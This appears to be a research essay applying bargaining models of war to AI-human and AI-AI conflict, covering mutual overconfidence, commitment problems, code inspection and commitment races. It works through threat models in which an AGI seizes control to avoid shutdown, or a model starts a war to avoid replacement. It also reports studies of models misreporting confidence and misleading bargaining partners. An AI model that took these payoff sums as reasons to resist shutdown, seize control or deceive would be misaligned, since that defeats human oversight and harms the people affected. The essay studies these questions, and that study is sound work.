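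1. A believes it would win with probability *p* and would lose *a* by fighting, so it refuses any share below *p* − *a*.
2. B believes it would win with probability *r* and would lose *b* by fighting, so it refuses any share below *r* − *b*.
3. The prize is worth 1, so both can be satisfied only if (*p* − *a*) + (*r* − *b*) is 1 or less.
4. No deal exists when *p* + *r* − 1 is greater than *a* + *b*.

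In Fearon's extreme case, two sides dispute $100, a fight would cost each of them $20, and each is certain of winning. Each therefore demands at least $80, but they have only $100 to share. A little mutual optimism still leaves room for a deal. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.7, B puts its own at 0.4, and each would lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting. Any deal that gives A between 0.6 and 0.7 of the prize is then acceptable to both.

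In Wei Dai's example, a faction of AIs thinks it has a 99% chance of winning a war against humans, who put their own chance at 50%. These probabilities add up to 149%, so war follows unless the two sides' combined losses from fighting would be at least 49% of the prize. The threshold is lower in Goldstein's version of the model, where fighting destroys a fraction of the prize and the winner keeps the rest. In that version, a deal is possible if war would destroy at least about 33% of the prize. Each side weights the damage by its own estimated chance of winning, and because those chances add up to more than 100%, the two sides together count more damage than there would be.

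If the AIs in this example are right about their chances, their accuracy doesn't help the two sides reach a deal, because the AIs have no reason to offer the humans more than 1% of the prize plus whatever the AIs would lose by fighting. They could try to change the humans' minds by demonstrating their strength, but the humans would have to believe that the demonstration wasn't a trick.

This arithmetic helps answer Barnett's question of why war should become more likely when a rational party replaces one of two irrational ones. Suppose two evenly matched human armies each overestimate their chances of winning by 0.15, so that their estimates add up to 1.3. If an equally strong AI with accurate beliefs replaces one army, the total falls to 1.15, and a less destructive war is enough to make a deal possible. So Barnett's doubt is justified, provided that humans judge AIs as well as they judge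 each other. Wei Dai doubts that they will, because they have no record of fighting AIs. In his example, the humans are wrong by 0.49 if the AIs are right, which is more than the two armies' combined error of 0.3.

### Why AI strength may be hard to judge

Goldstein gives several more reasons to expect errors. Developers measure AI systems with benchmarks, and nobody knows how to turn a percentage of correct answers into a chance of winning a war. The fighting might be over access to data or control of parts of the internet, and there are few similar conflicts to learn from. An AI's plans come from its training rather than from written rules, so even its developers can't read them. It may act unexpectedly in situations unlike its tests, and it may make decisions within nanoseconds.

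Goldstein recognises that two sides can both find a conflict's outcome hard to predict and still agree on the odds. Both might put their chance of winning at 50%, and then they can make a deal. He therefore adds reasons why AIs and humans would disagree about the odds, besides their different ways of analysing information. Many people may assume that AIs will always be docile, which amounts to putting the human chance of victory at 100%. A bluff may also work better when nobody has a good estimate to check it against.

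AIs could also be overconfident against humans. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) reports that 21 of 28 language models treated AI opponents in a strategic game as more rational than human ones. An AI that made the same assumption in war might underestimate human armies, though rationality in a game is only a small part of military strength.

Two AI agents can practise against copies of each other if their developers have published the models. They would still have no record of real fights, and either could behave unexpectedly in one.

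### A fight between agents that make no mistakes

Two sides with accurate beliefs can still fight if one knows something the other doesn't. Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1. A is either strong, with a 0.8 chance of beating B, or weak, with a 0.4 chance. A knows which, but B knows only that the two are equally likely. A fight would do each side damage worth 0.1, so a strong A will refuse any offer below 0.7 and a weak A will refuse any offer below 0.3. B makes one offer, which A can accept or answer by fighting.

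| B's offer to A | What B gets if A is strong | What B gets if A is weak | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3, by agreement | 0.3, by agreement | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.1, by fighting | 0.7, by agreement | 0.4 |

The offer of 0.7 secures peace, but B does better on average by offering 0.3 and accepting an even chance of war. An offer in between wouldn't help B, because it gives a weak A more than it needs and still doesn't satisfy a strong one. Clifton describes such choices as a trade-off between risk and reward.

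B would make the safe offer if it put the chance that A is strong above two thirds, or if each side would lose more than 0.2 of the prize by fighting. As things are, half of these disputes end in a fight that wastes 0.2 of the prize in total, even though both agents are rational and B's estimate of the odds is correct. An outsider who saw one of these fights could explain it only by saying that A happened to be strong, which fits the comparison with a coin toss in *War Is in the Error Term*.

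Once A refuses 0.3, B knows that A is strong and would rather give it 0.7 than fight. But if A expected a second offer, it would refuse the first even when weak. B can't tell a strong A from a weak one unless refusing is dangerous, and it is dangerous here because B won't improve its offer.

A would lose much less by just saying how strong it is. Fearon argues that a lack of information can't explain a war by itself, since the parties could talk, so an explanation must also show what stops them from telling the truth. Here, a weak A would get 0.7 instead of 0.3 if B believed it was strong, so B has no reason to believe A's claim to be strong, even when it's true.

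### Whether rational agents must agree on the odds

Some people expect sufficiently rational agents to avoid fighting by agreeing on each side's chance of winning and dividing the prize in proportion. The economist John Harsanyi held that two rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs. Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem also covers agents with different information. Under the theorem, two agents must assign the same probability to an event if they have a *common prior* and their current probabilities for the event are *common knowledge*. They have a common prior if they would have assigned the same probabilities before either learned anything private. Their current probabilities are common knowledge if each knows the other's, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

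A dice game in Fey and Ramsay's *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) shows why such agents wouldn't fight out of mutual optimism. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own roll. If both agree to play, whoever rolled higher wins 1 from the other, and each also pays a small fee. If either declines, nobody pays anything.

An opponent's willingness to fight is evidence of the opponent's strength, as Alice and Bob's game shows. Alice might first plan to play with a 4 or more, because a 4 beats three of Bob's six possible rolls and loses to only two. But Bob will think the same way, so he will agree only if he has at least a 4. Alice's 4 can then tie at best, and she should decline with it. Bob should do the same, so he now plays only with a 5 or a 6, and Alice's 5 becomes a bad bet. That leaves the 6s, which can only tie with each other and lose the fee, so nobody ever plays.

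Fey and Ramsay prove a general version of this result for wars that both sides know to be wasteful and that happen only if both choose to fight. They also show that it still holds under some kinds of imperfect reasoning, such as taking information at face value.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that either side can prevent war by declining to fight, just as either player can decline in the dice game. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that a country can't impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. They argue that beliefs can lead rational agents to fight, both through the trade-off between risk and return and through costly attempts to signal strength. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, find that mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war in models where either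 side can start a war alone.

The fight between B and a strong A is a war of this kind. By the time it starts, B has learned from A's refusal that A's chance of winning is 0.8, so B puts its own at 0.2 and the two beliefs add up to one. The agents agree on the odds, as Aumann's theorem would lead us to expect. They still fight because B made its offer before it knew A was strong.

AI agents may also fail to meet the theorem's conditions. Two copies of one model might have something close to a common prior, but models trained by different companies on different data might not. Fearon adds that analysts with the same facts can disagree because war is complicated and their ability to reason about it is limited. The same would be true of any AI with finite computing power. The theorem also assumes that each agent knows what the other really believes, but a weak A has a strong incentive to hide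 its beliefs.

### What inspecting each other's code could do

A software agent can back up its claims by letting another agent examine it. Suppose A can prove its strength without giving anything up. If A is strong, it does so, and B offers it 0.7, or slightly more to give it a reason to provide the proof. If A proves nothing, B concludes that A is weak and offers it 0.3. They never fight, and B gets about 0.5 on average instead of 0.4.

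The same reasoning applies when there are many levels of strength. The strongest agents reveal their strength, then the strongest of the remaining agents have reason to reveal theirs to distinguish themselves from weaker ones, and so on. Economists call this *unravelling*. Clifton points out that it can fail when an agent can't reveal its strength without revealing something else.

For example, A might be strong only because it has found a flaw in B's software. If A proves its strength by showing B the flaw, B will repair it. A's chance of winning then falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the least A will accept falls from 0.7 to 0.3, so A would do better to keep the flaw secret and risk a fight.

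Clifton suggests two ways around this. B could bind itself in advance not to use what it learns against A. Or the two agents could make copies of themselves that inspect each other and send back only the information needed for the bargain, which in this example would be the number 0.8. According to a 2022 paper by DiGiovanni and Clifton, agents that can disclose information on such conditions, and can bind themselves to a settlement, always have an efficient equilibrium.

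That result is about what ideal agents could do, and a rival may learn much less from inspecting a real one. B couldn't read A's chance of winning a war directly from A's weights, so it might have to run a copy of A through thousands of simulated fights. B could learn how to beat A in the process unless something stopped it from keeping the results. The outcome of a war would also depend on facts outside the code, such as how many processors A controls and who its allies are. And B would need to know that the code it inspected was the code A was running.

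Clifton also cautions that early AGIs might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can examine each other properly. An agent that stops to build a more transparent successor may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Even very advanced agents might be so complicated that others could learn how willing they are to fight only by running simulations that take a lot of compute.

### How well present models judge their chances

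A debate is a useful test of mutual optimism because only one side can win. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, held 60 debates between ten language models, none newer than early 2025. After its speech in each of the three rounds, each model privately estimated its chance of winning. The average estimate was 73% after the opening speeches, which the models wrote without seeing their opponents' arguments, and rose to 83% by the end. In 62% of the debates, both sides' final estimates were 75% or more.

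Two parties to a dispute who each put their chances at 83% would have no deal available unless fighting cost them about two thirds of the prize between them. Better information reduced the problem in the experiment but didn't remove it:

| What the models knew | Average confidence at the start | Average confidence at the end | Total cost of fighting needed for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| They were debating a different model | 73% | 83% | 67% |
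| Their opponent was equally capable | 64% | 75% | 50% |
| Their chance was exactly 50% | 50% | 57% | 14% |

(The last column applies the formula for mutual optimism to the closing averages.) Prompting the models to consider why the opponent might win also helped, limiting the rise in confidence to about 3 percentage points, though their confidence still started at 67%.

Prasad and Nguyen couldn't establish who won, because their AI judges often disagreed. This doesn't affect the main finding, since two opponents can't both have an 83% chance of winning. A more serious doubt is whether a model would act on these estimates. The models lost nothing by overstating their chances, and nobody offered them a settlement. Human college debaters are overconfident too, putting their chance of winning at about 65% on average, and people still settle most of their disputes.

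Two models' errors may also partly cancel out. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) compared how often models thought their answers were better than other models' with how often this was true. DeepSeek-V3, one of the stronger models, claimed to win 73% of the comparisons and won 66%. Weaker models underestimated themselves. If the same pattern holds in conflicts, mutual optimism would mostly be a danger between two strong agents.

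Most other measurements come from tasks without an opponent, and they also show overconfidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. All of them expected to do better than they did. More capable Claude models tended to be less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. *Blind Spots* (2026) found gaps of 13 to 41 percentage points between models' predicted and actual success on command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 had the smallest gaps, and Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, had the largest.

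More thinking doesn't reliably improve calibration. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), models answered 300 questions from a prediction market. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning had the worst calibration, with an average gap of about 40 points between confidence and accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best, at 12 points.

A newer model did even worse on much harder problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved geometry problems that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. On average it gave itself a 62% chance of settling each problem it chose, but it settled only 10% of them. Some of this gap comes from selection, because a model that picks the problems it feels surest about will pick many where it has overestimated its chances. But an agent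 choosing which rivals to attack would make the same kind of selection.

*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) looked at decisions to attack more directly. It used a version of chess in which each player can secretly move royal status from one piece to another, and capturing the royal piece wins. On every turn, the model stated where it thought its opponent's royal piece was. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured a piece that it had called more than 50% likely to be the royal one, it was right in 1 of 62 cases. This is a small model with unusually poor calibration. The other models tested showed the same pattern, but it was weaker and based on far fewer captures. Joshi notes that a model can win despite such errors, so its win record wouldn't reveal them.

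These experiments are mostly about honest error, but models also misreport information they have. *The Confidence Game* (2026) told a model its true chance of getting a task right and let it choose what to report to a user, who then decided whether to hand over the task. The model often reported high confidence when it should have reported low. Better calibration wouldn't have prevented this, since the model had already been given the true probability.

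Misleading claims don't always prevent a deal. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of language models bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In most trials, at least one side didn't know the worst price the other would accept. Models that knew both sides' limits regularly misled the other side about their own, usually without telling an outright lie. Yet all five models tested reached a deal in at least 97.5% of trials under every condition. The side that knew less tended to get the better price, because it opened with an ambitious demand and the other side gave way.

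These bargains were easier than the one between A and B. The seller's limit for a kilogram of rice was always below $2.10 and the buyer's was always above it, so both could accept $2.10 whatever their hidden limits were. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained some models to earn more from their bargains. Those models got better deals and became less honest, but two trained models bargaining with each other gained less in total than two untrained ones.

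## Promises that cannot be kept, and ways to make them binding

Two agents can know each other's strength exactly and still fight, because they expect that strength to change. Suppose A and B dispute a data centre that produces 1 unit of value in every period. A unit next period is worth 0.9 of a unit now, so everything the data centre will ever produce is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 units now. A would win a war today with probability 0.7. But B will finish a better model next period, and A's chance will then drop to 0.2 and stay there. A war reduces each side's payoff by 0.5 whenever they fight it, and the winner keeps the data centre for good.

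1. If A attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.5 = 6.5. B expects 0.3 × 10 − 0.5 = 2.5.
2. If A waits, B can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 = 7.5 from a war next period. B will then leave A no more than 10 − 7.5 = 2.5.
3. The most B can add to this is everything the data centre produces today, which is 1.
4. So peace gives A at most 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25, half of what it expects from attacking now.

A therefore attacks, although the war leaves the two with 9 between them instead of 10. Both would do better if A took 0.7 of the output in every period, which is worth 7 to A and 3 to B. B would agree to this today, but next period it would expect 7.5 from fighting and only 3 from keeping the deal, and A can foresee this. This inability to commit is usually called a *commitment problem*, and a war that the declining side starts because of it is a *preventive war*.

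The example adapts a model by Powell, in which war destroys a fraction of the prize. He shows that the parties fight if power shifts by more in one period than they would save by keeping the peace. In the example, what B can secure by force rises from 2.5 to 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75 in today's value, a shift of 4.25, while peace saves only 1. If the agents are very patient and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough to cause a war.

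The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If A's chance of winning fell from 0.7 to 0.2 over twenty periods, B could give A 0.875 in the first period and slightly less in each later one, and A would never do better by fighting. If the same fall took only five periods, B couldn't give A enough, and A would attack at once.

This is the problem behind Wei Dai's question to Barnett about a stronger AI faction dispossessing humans later. The humans are in A's position in the example. Learning that the AIs sincerely mean to keep the deal would not help the humans much, because the outcome depends on what the AIs will want once they are stronger. Courts would help only if the AIs were still unable to overrule them at that point.

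### First strikes, strategic prizes and the cost of deterrence

An advantage in attacking first can also make peace impossible. Suppose two evenly matched agents are in dispute over the data centre, and a fight would destroy a fifth of its value. If whoever strikes first wins 65% of the time, each agent expects 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 of the original value from striking first, so no split can satisfy both. If the attacker won only 60% of the time, each would expect 0.48, and an even split would satisfy both. Powell treats this as another shift in power, since an agent that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike. A secret flaw in a rival's software might give an AI agent this kind of advantage, because the flaw is useful only until the rival repairs it.

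Some prizes make their owner stronger. An agent that gets more of the data centre's racks can run more copies of itself, which helps it in the next dispute. Fearon showed in a 1996 paper that this need not lead to war if each small concession makes only a small difference to the balance of power. The stronger side keeps asking for a little more, and the weaker side, which always does as well by giving way as by fighting, loses its territory a piece at a time. War becomes possible when one concession makes a large difference, as giving up a mountain pass might. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, Powell finds that the concession has to shift the chance of winning by at least about 25 percentage points to make fighting certain.

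War can also result when factions within one party cannot make binding promises to each other. In another of Powell's models, a ruling faction goes to war because victory would help it stay in power. An AI model that expects its developer to replace it could have the same motive. Suppose the model in charge of A's resources keeps 90% of them, and would keep 10% if its successor took over. It has a 50% chance of staying in charge after a settlement, but is certain to stay if A wins a war. A has a 70% chance of winning, and war destroys a tenth of the prize. War is worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.567 of the prize to the model. Under a settlement, the model expects to keep half of whatever A receives on average, which is only 0.5 even if A receives the whole prize. The model and its successor would both gain if the successor could promise to share more, but the successor has no way to make that promise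 binding.

Finally, deterring a rival forever may cost more than fighting it once. Suppose each of two equal agents gets half the data centre's output but must spend 0.25 in every period on arms to keep it. Peace is then worth 0.25/(1 − 0.9) = 2.5 to each. If the winner of a war never has to arm again, fighting now is worth 5 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 4.25, after paying for this period's arms. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war, or into some form of dictatorship.

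Wei Dai similarly suspects that a peace both sides can trust might take more resources than a war. In a competitive world, though, the winner would still have to arm against everyone else, so eliminating one rival would save it less.

### A model of AGI and the off-switch

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) asks when an AGI would seize control from the people who can shut it down. In his main example, the AGI receives a reward of 1 in every period it runs, values each period at 0.99 of the one before, and faces a 1% chance of shutdown each period. Cooperating is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.25. Seizing control means receiving nothing this period and then running forever, which is worth 99 minus any losses from the takeover. The AGI gains from seizing control if those losses are less than 48.75. If it valued each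 period at 0.9 of the one before and faced a 10% chance of shutdown, it would gain only if the losses were less than about 3.74.

Saklakov then lets the human authorities choose between trusting the AGI and shutting it down before it can seize control. He concludes that if the AGI would lose nothing by seizing control, conflict is the only equilibrium, because the authorities expect an attack and act first, so the AGI gains nothing by cooperating. If the AGI would lose by seizing control, peace can also be an equilibrium. He conjectures that a single AGI with nothing to lose could destabilise a world with several AGIs.

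The proof is informal, and the result depends on strong assumptions, including that takeovers always succeed. If they succeeded only half the time and failure meant shutdown, a takeover would be worth at most 49.5, so the AGI would cooperate even if the attack itself caused it no losses. The model also leaves out bargaining and keeps the chance of shutdown fixed. If humans could make a binding promise never to shut the AGI down, cooperating would be worth 100, more than any takeover. In this model, then, the AGI has a motive to attack because humans can't make that promise, and they may also have good reasons not to make it.

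### Why Goldstein expects these problems with AI

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large shifts in power between AIs and humans. AI performance improves predictably with more data and computing power, and companies have financial reasons to supply both. New abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AIs may increasingly help build better AIs. Fast shifts are especially dangerous because the declining side has little time to arm, find allies or reach an agreement. One of his historical examples is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons.

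The most important deals might also shift power. Humans might want an off-switch, which would make the AIs weaker. The AIs might want a right to improve themselves, and Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on this, since even a small improvement would make them stronger. But Fearon found that bargaining can work when power shifts in small steps. A limit on how quickly AIs improve, which Goldstein recommends, could therefore make some deals possible, provided both sides could see whether the AIs were keeping to it.

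Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarises an article he wrote with Alexandre Debs, which argues that most large and rapid shifts in power between states come from deliberate military investment. In their account, peace always prevails if rivals can see the investment perfectly, because a state that expects to provoke an attack won't invest. Training a large AI model takes a great deal of hardware and electricity, so rivals might notice it. A better algorithm that ran on the same machines would be much harder to notice.

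Goldstein also worries that AIs and humans would be unable to limit a war once it had started. He gives each side a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side limits itself, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should limit itself only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies often limit their wars by settling on a limit that both can recognise, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons. These *focal points* work best when both sides have similar things to lose. But AIs may have no civilians or cities of their own, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

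Goldstein suggests deliberately creating focal points, for example by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city to a computing cluster. Two AI agents might need less help finding a focal point, because both would have weights and data centres. "We don't delete each other's weights" would be a fairly obvious limit on conflict between them.

### Programs that read each other

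A software agent might be able to show a rival exactly how it will make its decisions, which a state can't do even if it publishes its treaties. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) explores what this would make possible in a game where players submit programs instead of choosing actions, and each program reads the other before it acts.

In the weekly trade described earlier, each agent gets 3 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the agents met only once, both would ordinarily cheat. But suppose each agent submits a program, and A submits this one: "If the other program is identical to this one, be honest. Otherwise, cheat."

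1. If B submits the same program, both are honest and B gets 3.
2. If B submits anything else, A's program cheats, so B gets 1 by cheating or 0 by being honest.
3. B therefore does best by submitting the same program, and the same is true of A.

This is a *program equilibrium*, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own program. Neither agent has to be patient or care about its reputation. The commitment has to be conditional, because an agent that bound itself to be honest whatever happened would get 0 from a cheater.

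The program is fragile, since a single extra space in B's copy would make A cheat. A sturdier program, called DupocBot, searches for a proof that the other program will be honest with it, and cheats if it doesn't find one. It considers only proofs up to a certain length, so the search always ends. Nobody can exploit DupocBot if its system of logic proves only true statements.

It is less clear what two DupocBots would do, since each seems to be waiting for the other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier result that they are honest with each other if the limit on proof length is high enough. The result relies on Löb's theorem, a theorem of logic. Roughly, if a system can prove that a proof of the bots' honesty would make them honest, then it can prove that they will be honest. DupocBot's code makes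 the first statement provable, so each bot's search for a proof succeeds.

Real agents will rarely see everything about each other, so Duclaux and colleagues study programs that receive only a belief about the opponent's program. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium, and also produced more cooperation when successful programs spread through a population. Cooperation doesn't require perfect transparency. Suppose A is honest unless it spots that B's program is a cheat, and it spots cheats with probability *t*. Cheating then gives B 5 if A misses it and 1 if A spots it, which averages 5 − 4*t*. Honesty gives B 3, so B has no reason to cheat if *t* is at least 0.5. This assumes that A never mistakes an honest program for a cheat.

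Clifton relies on a much more general theorem from Kalai and colleagues' *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010). It concerns *conditional commitments*, binding policies that depend on what the other party has bound itself to do. With the right conditional commitments, two players can reach in equilibrium any outcome that gives each at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. This holds even if they have to draw lots to produce the outcome and either remains free to commit to nothing.

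In the trading example, each agent can secure 1 by cheating, so the theorem allows an outcome in which each gets 3. It also allows a lottery in which both are honest half the time and B cheats an honest A the other half, which gives A 1.5 and B 4. The theorem doesn't determine which outcome occurs, so each agent has a reason to rush to commit first.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends this work to agents with secrets. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that A is strong only because of a flaw in B's software. A's program can be written to reveal the flaw only if B's program will still give A 0.7 of the prize after the flaw is fixed, and B's can be written to promise the 0.7 only if A proves it is strong. Each program reads the other before either reveals anything, so neither agent has to act first and trust the other to follow through.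 DiGiovanni and Clifton also show how actual programs could come close to the efficient equilibrium in their theorem.

A binding program would also avert the preventive war. B's program could give A 0.7 of the output every period as long as A's program didn't attack, with no way for B to stop it. But B's strength next period comes from a new model, and if that model runs on different code, a promise built into the old code doesn't bind it. The program that transfers the output would have to control the data centre no matter which model B was using.

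### Joint ownership and changing one's own goals

Two agents that can't trust each other's promises could hand their weapons and resources to a single agent that serves them both. They would have to decide how much weight it gives each of them. If they have the same beliefs, fixed weights are enough. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that parties with different beliefs can do better if the weights shift towards whichever party makes better predictions.

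In the paper's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake and 20 from half. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. An even split gives each 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27.

The robot can reach this result by multiplying each owner's weight by the probability that the owner gave to what the robot sees. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 20. If the weights were fixed, the owners could not both expect 27.

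This could turn mutual optimism into a reason to merge. Two agents that each expect to win a war could both welcome a joint agent that favours whichever of them is right, as long as something less destructive than a war can test their predictions. However, Critch and Russell assume that the parties know each other's views and still disagree. They also point out that the parties must be willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled. Bob, for example, gets nothing once the robot has seen a red cake, so he would then like to leave.

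If a merger replaced both owners with a joint agent, neither owner could later leave. An agent that wants paperclips and one that wants staples might accept this, because a joint agent can make both. An agent that wants resources for itself has more reason to refuse, unless it counts the joint agent as itself. It might prefer to remain a separate owner and give up only its means of fighting, but then someone has to check that it has really given them up.

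An agent could also make itself trustworthy by changing what it wants. James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström discuss this in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). The thesis is roughly that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal and has no special reason to change that goal. They argue instead that an agent whose goals others can partly see may gain by changing them, because others will then treat it differently.

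In the preventive war, B would expect 7.5 from breaking its promise and 3 from keeping it. If B rewrote its goals so that breaking the promise felt as bad as losing 5 units, it would keep the promise, and A could safely accept the deal. B would also have little reason to change its goals back, since by its new goals, anything that led it to break its word would be bad. But Miller and his co-authors note that changing goals can also help an agent make threats, and they say that nothing in their analysis weakens the case for worrying about AGI.

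### What makes these tools hard to use

All these methods fail if B can show A one program and then run another. Some computer chips can sign a statement of which program they are running, but A would have to trust the manufacturer and believe that B hadn't tampered with the chip. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such chips. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that it may be impractical for agents to reveal their commitments or source code, and that different agents may implement commitments in incompatible ways.

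Even if B runs the program it showed, it may have a hidden copy of itself elsewhere that the program doesn't bind. Suppose they have agreed that A gets 0.7 of the output, and A thinks there is a probability *h* that a hidden copy of B will attack next period. A would expect 0.2 × 10 − 0.5 = 1.5 from that war, so the deal is worth 0.7 + 0.9 × (7(1 − *h*) + 1.5*h*) = 7 − 4.95*h* to A. If *h* is above about 10%, this is less than the 6.5 from attacking now. So A would need to be fairly sure it had seen all of B's hardware, which is much the same problem weapons inspectors have with states.

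What one agent can prove about another is also limited. DupocBot reasons about short programs with exact rules, but a language model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. Saklakov points out that even predicting the best plan of an agent with incomplete information about the world can, in the worst case, take an impractical amount of computation. Agents could avoid this by leaving a decision to a short program that both can read. The program could hold a payment and release it on agreed conditions, but it couldn't stop the agent that wrote it from attacking in some other way.

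Language models can already read short programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs that people had written to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and replaced the names of the strategies, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance. None of the programs was written to deceive the models, so the results are only weak evidence of how well models would spot one that was.

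In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had pairs of agents built on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other, and rewrite them after seeing their opponent's program from the previous round. They told some agents to maximise their own payoff, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit their opponents and were the only ones to use feints, but they didn't do substantially better than the agents they played against. The agents told not to deceive often wrote defences against exploitation or copied their opponent's approach.

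This is mildly encouraging, but these agents could replace their programs after every round, so none was bound for long. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite earlier work in which agents that learned by trial and error failed to settle on cooperation even though they were transparent to each other.

The tools may also arrive too late, as Clifton fears they will for early AGIs. In the preventive war, A has one period to act. If hardware that can prove what B is running takes two periods to build, A still does better to attack now, even if the hardware is certain to work.

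## Refusing to bargain

Even if A and B know exactly how strong they both are, and each can bind itself to keep any deal it makes, they can still fight over the data centre. Each may hold out for a larger share because it expects the other to give way. This refusal is a tactic, and either agent would drop it if it knew the other would hold out too. But A may also refuse because it dislikes B's success so much that no deal is worth having, and then learning B's plans would not change its decision.

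### Two agents that each insist on 60%

Economists often study hold-outs with a game that John Nash introduced in the 1950s. Two agents each name the share they want without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to no more than the whole, each agent gets what it asked for. Otherwise both get nothing.

If B asks for 40%, A does best by asking for 60%, because a smaller demand would get it less and a larger one would get it nothing. Likewise, if A asks for 60%, B does best by asking for 40%. These two demands are an equilibrium, but so are 50% and 50%, 90% and 10%, and every other pair that adds up to 100%. Both agents asking for everything is also an equilibrium, since neither can gain by changing only its own demand.

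Agents can't work out which equilibrium to expect from rationality alone. Suppose A believes that B will ask for either 40% or 60%. If A asks for 40%, it gets 0.4 for certain. If it asks for 60%, it gets 0.6 when B asks for 40% and nothing when B asks for 60%. So A should ask for 60% if it thinks B is more than two thirds likely to ask for 40%. If B thinks the same about A, both ask for 60% and get nothing. Each guessed wrong about the other's plan, though not about its strength, a problem Clifton calls miscoordination.

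Holding out is more tempting when a fight does less damage. Suppose each agent will ask for either 45% or 55% of the prize, and they clash if both ask for 55%. If a clash leaves both with nothing, A should ask for 55% only if it is at least 82% sure that B will ask for 45%. If a clash leads instead to the even fight that destroys a fifth of the prize, A still expects to get 40% of the prize from fighting, so it needs to be only 33% sure.

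Two identical agents might avoid this by settling on an even split, which is an obvious choice for both. But if one agent has a 70% chance of winning a war, it has no reason to find an even split obvious, and several other divisions seem about equally natural.

### Racing to commit first

Agents with conflicting demands could talk and then lower them, unless they have already made it impossible to do so. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, gives an example in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each build a successor that is committed to demanding 60% of a resource. Because each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has too.

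They would take this risk because the first to commit has a large advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) compares this race to commit to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. Similarly, if A locks in a demand for 90% and B sees this in time, B can only choose between 10% and nothing.

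Suppose each agent can lock in a demand *d* or wait. If only one locks in, it gets *d* and the other gets the rest. If both wait, they split the prize evenly, and if both lock in, they get nothing. In the equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each locks in with probability 2*d* − 1.

| Demand an agent can lock in | Chance that each agent locks | Chance that both lock | Average payoff to each |
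|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 4% | 0.48 |
| 75% | 50% | 25% | 0.38 |
| 90% | 80% | 64% | 0.18 |

Both would do better if neither could lock in anything, since each would then get 0.5.

As a precaution, A could demand 60% but back down if B turns out to have made an incompatible demand. But B can then lock in 90%, knowing that A will give way. An AI that expects this may prefer a demand it can't take back.

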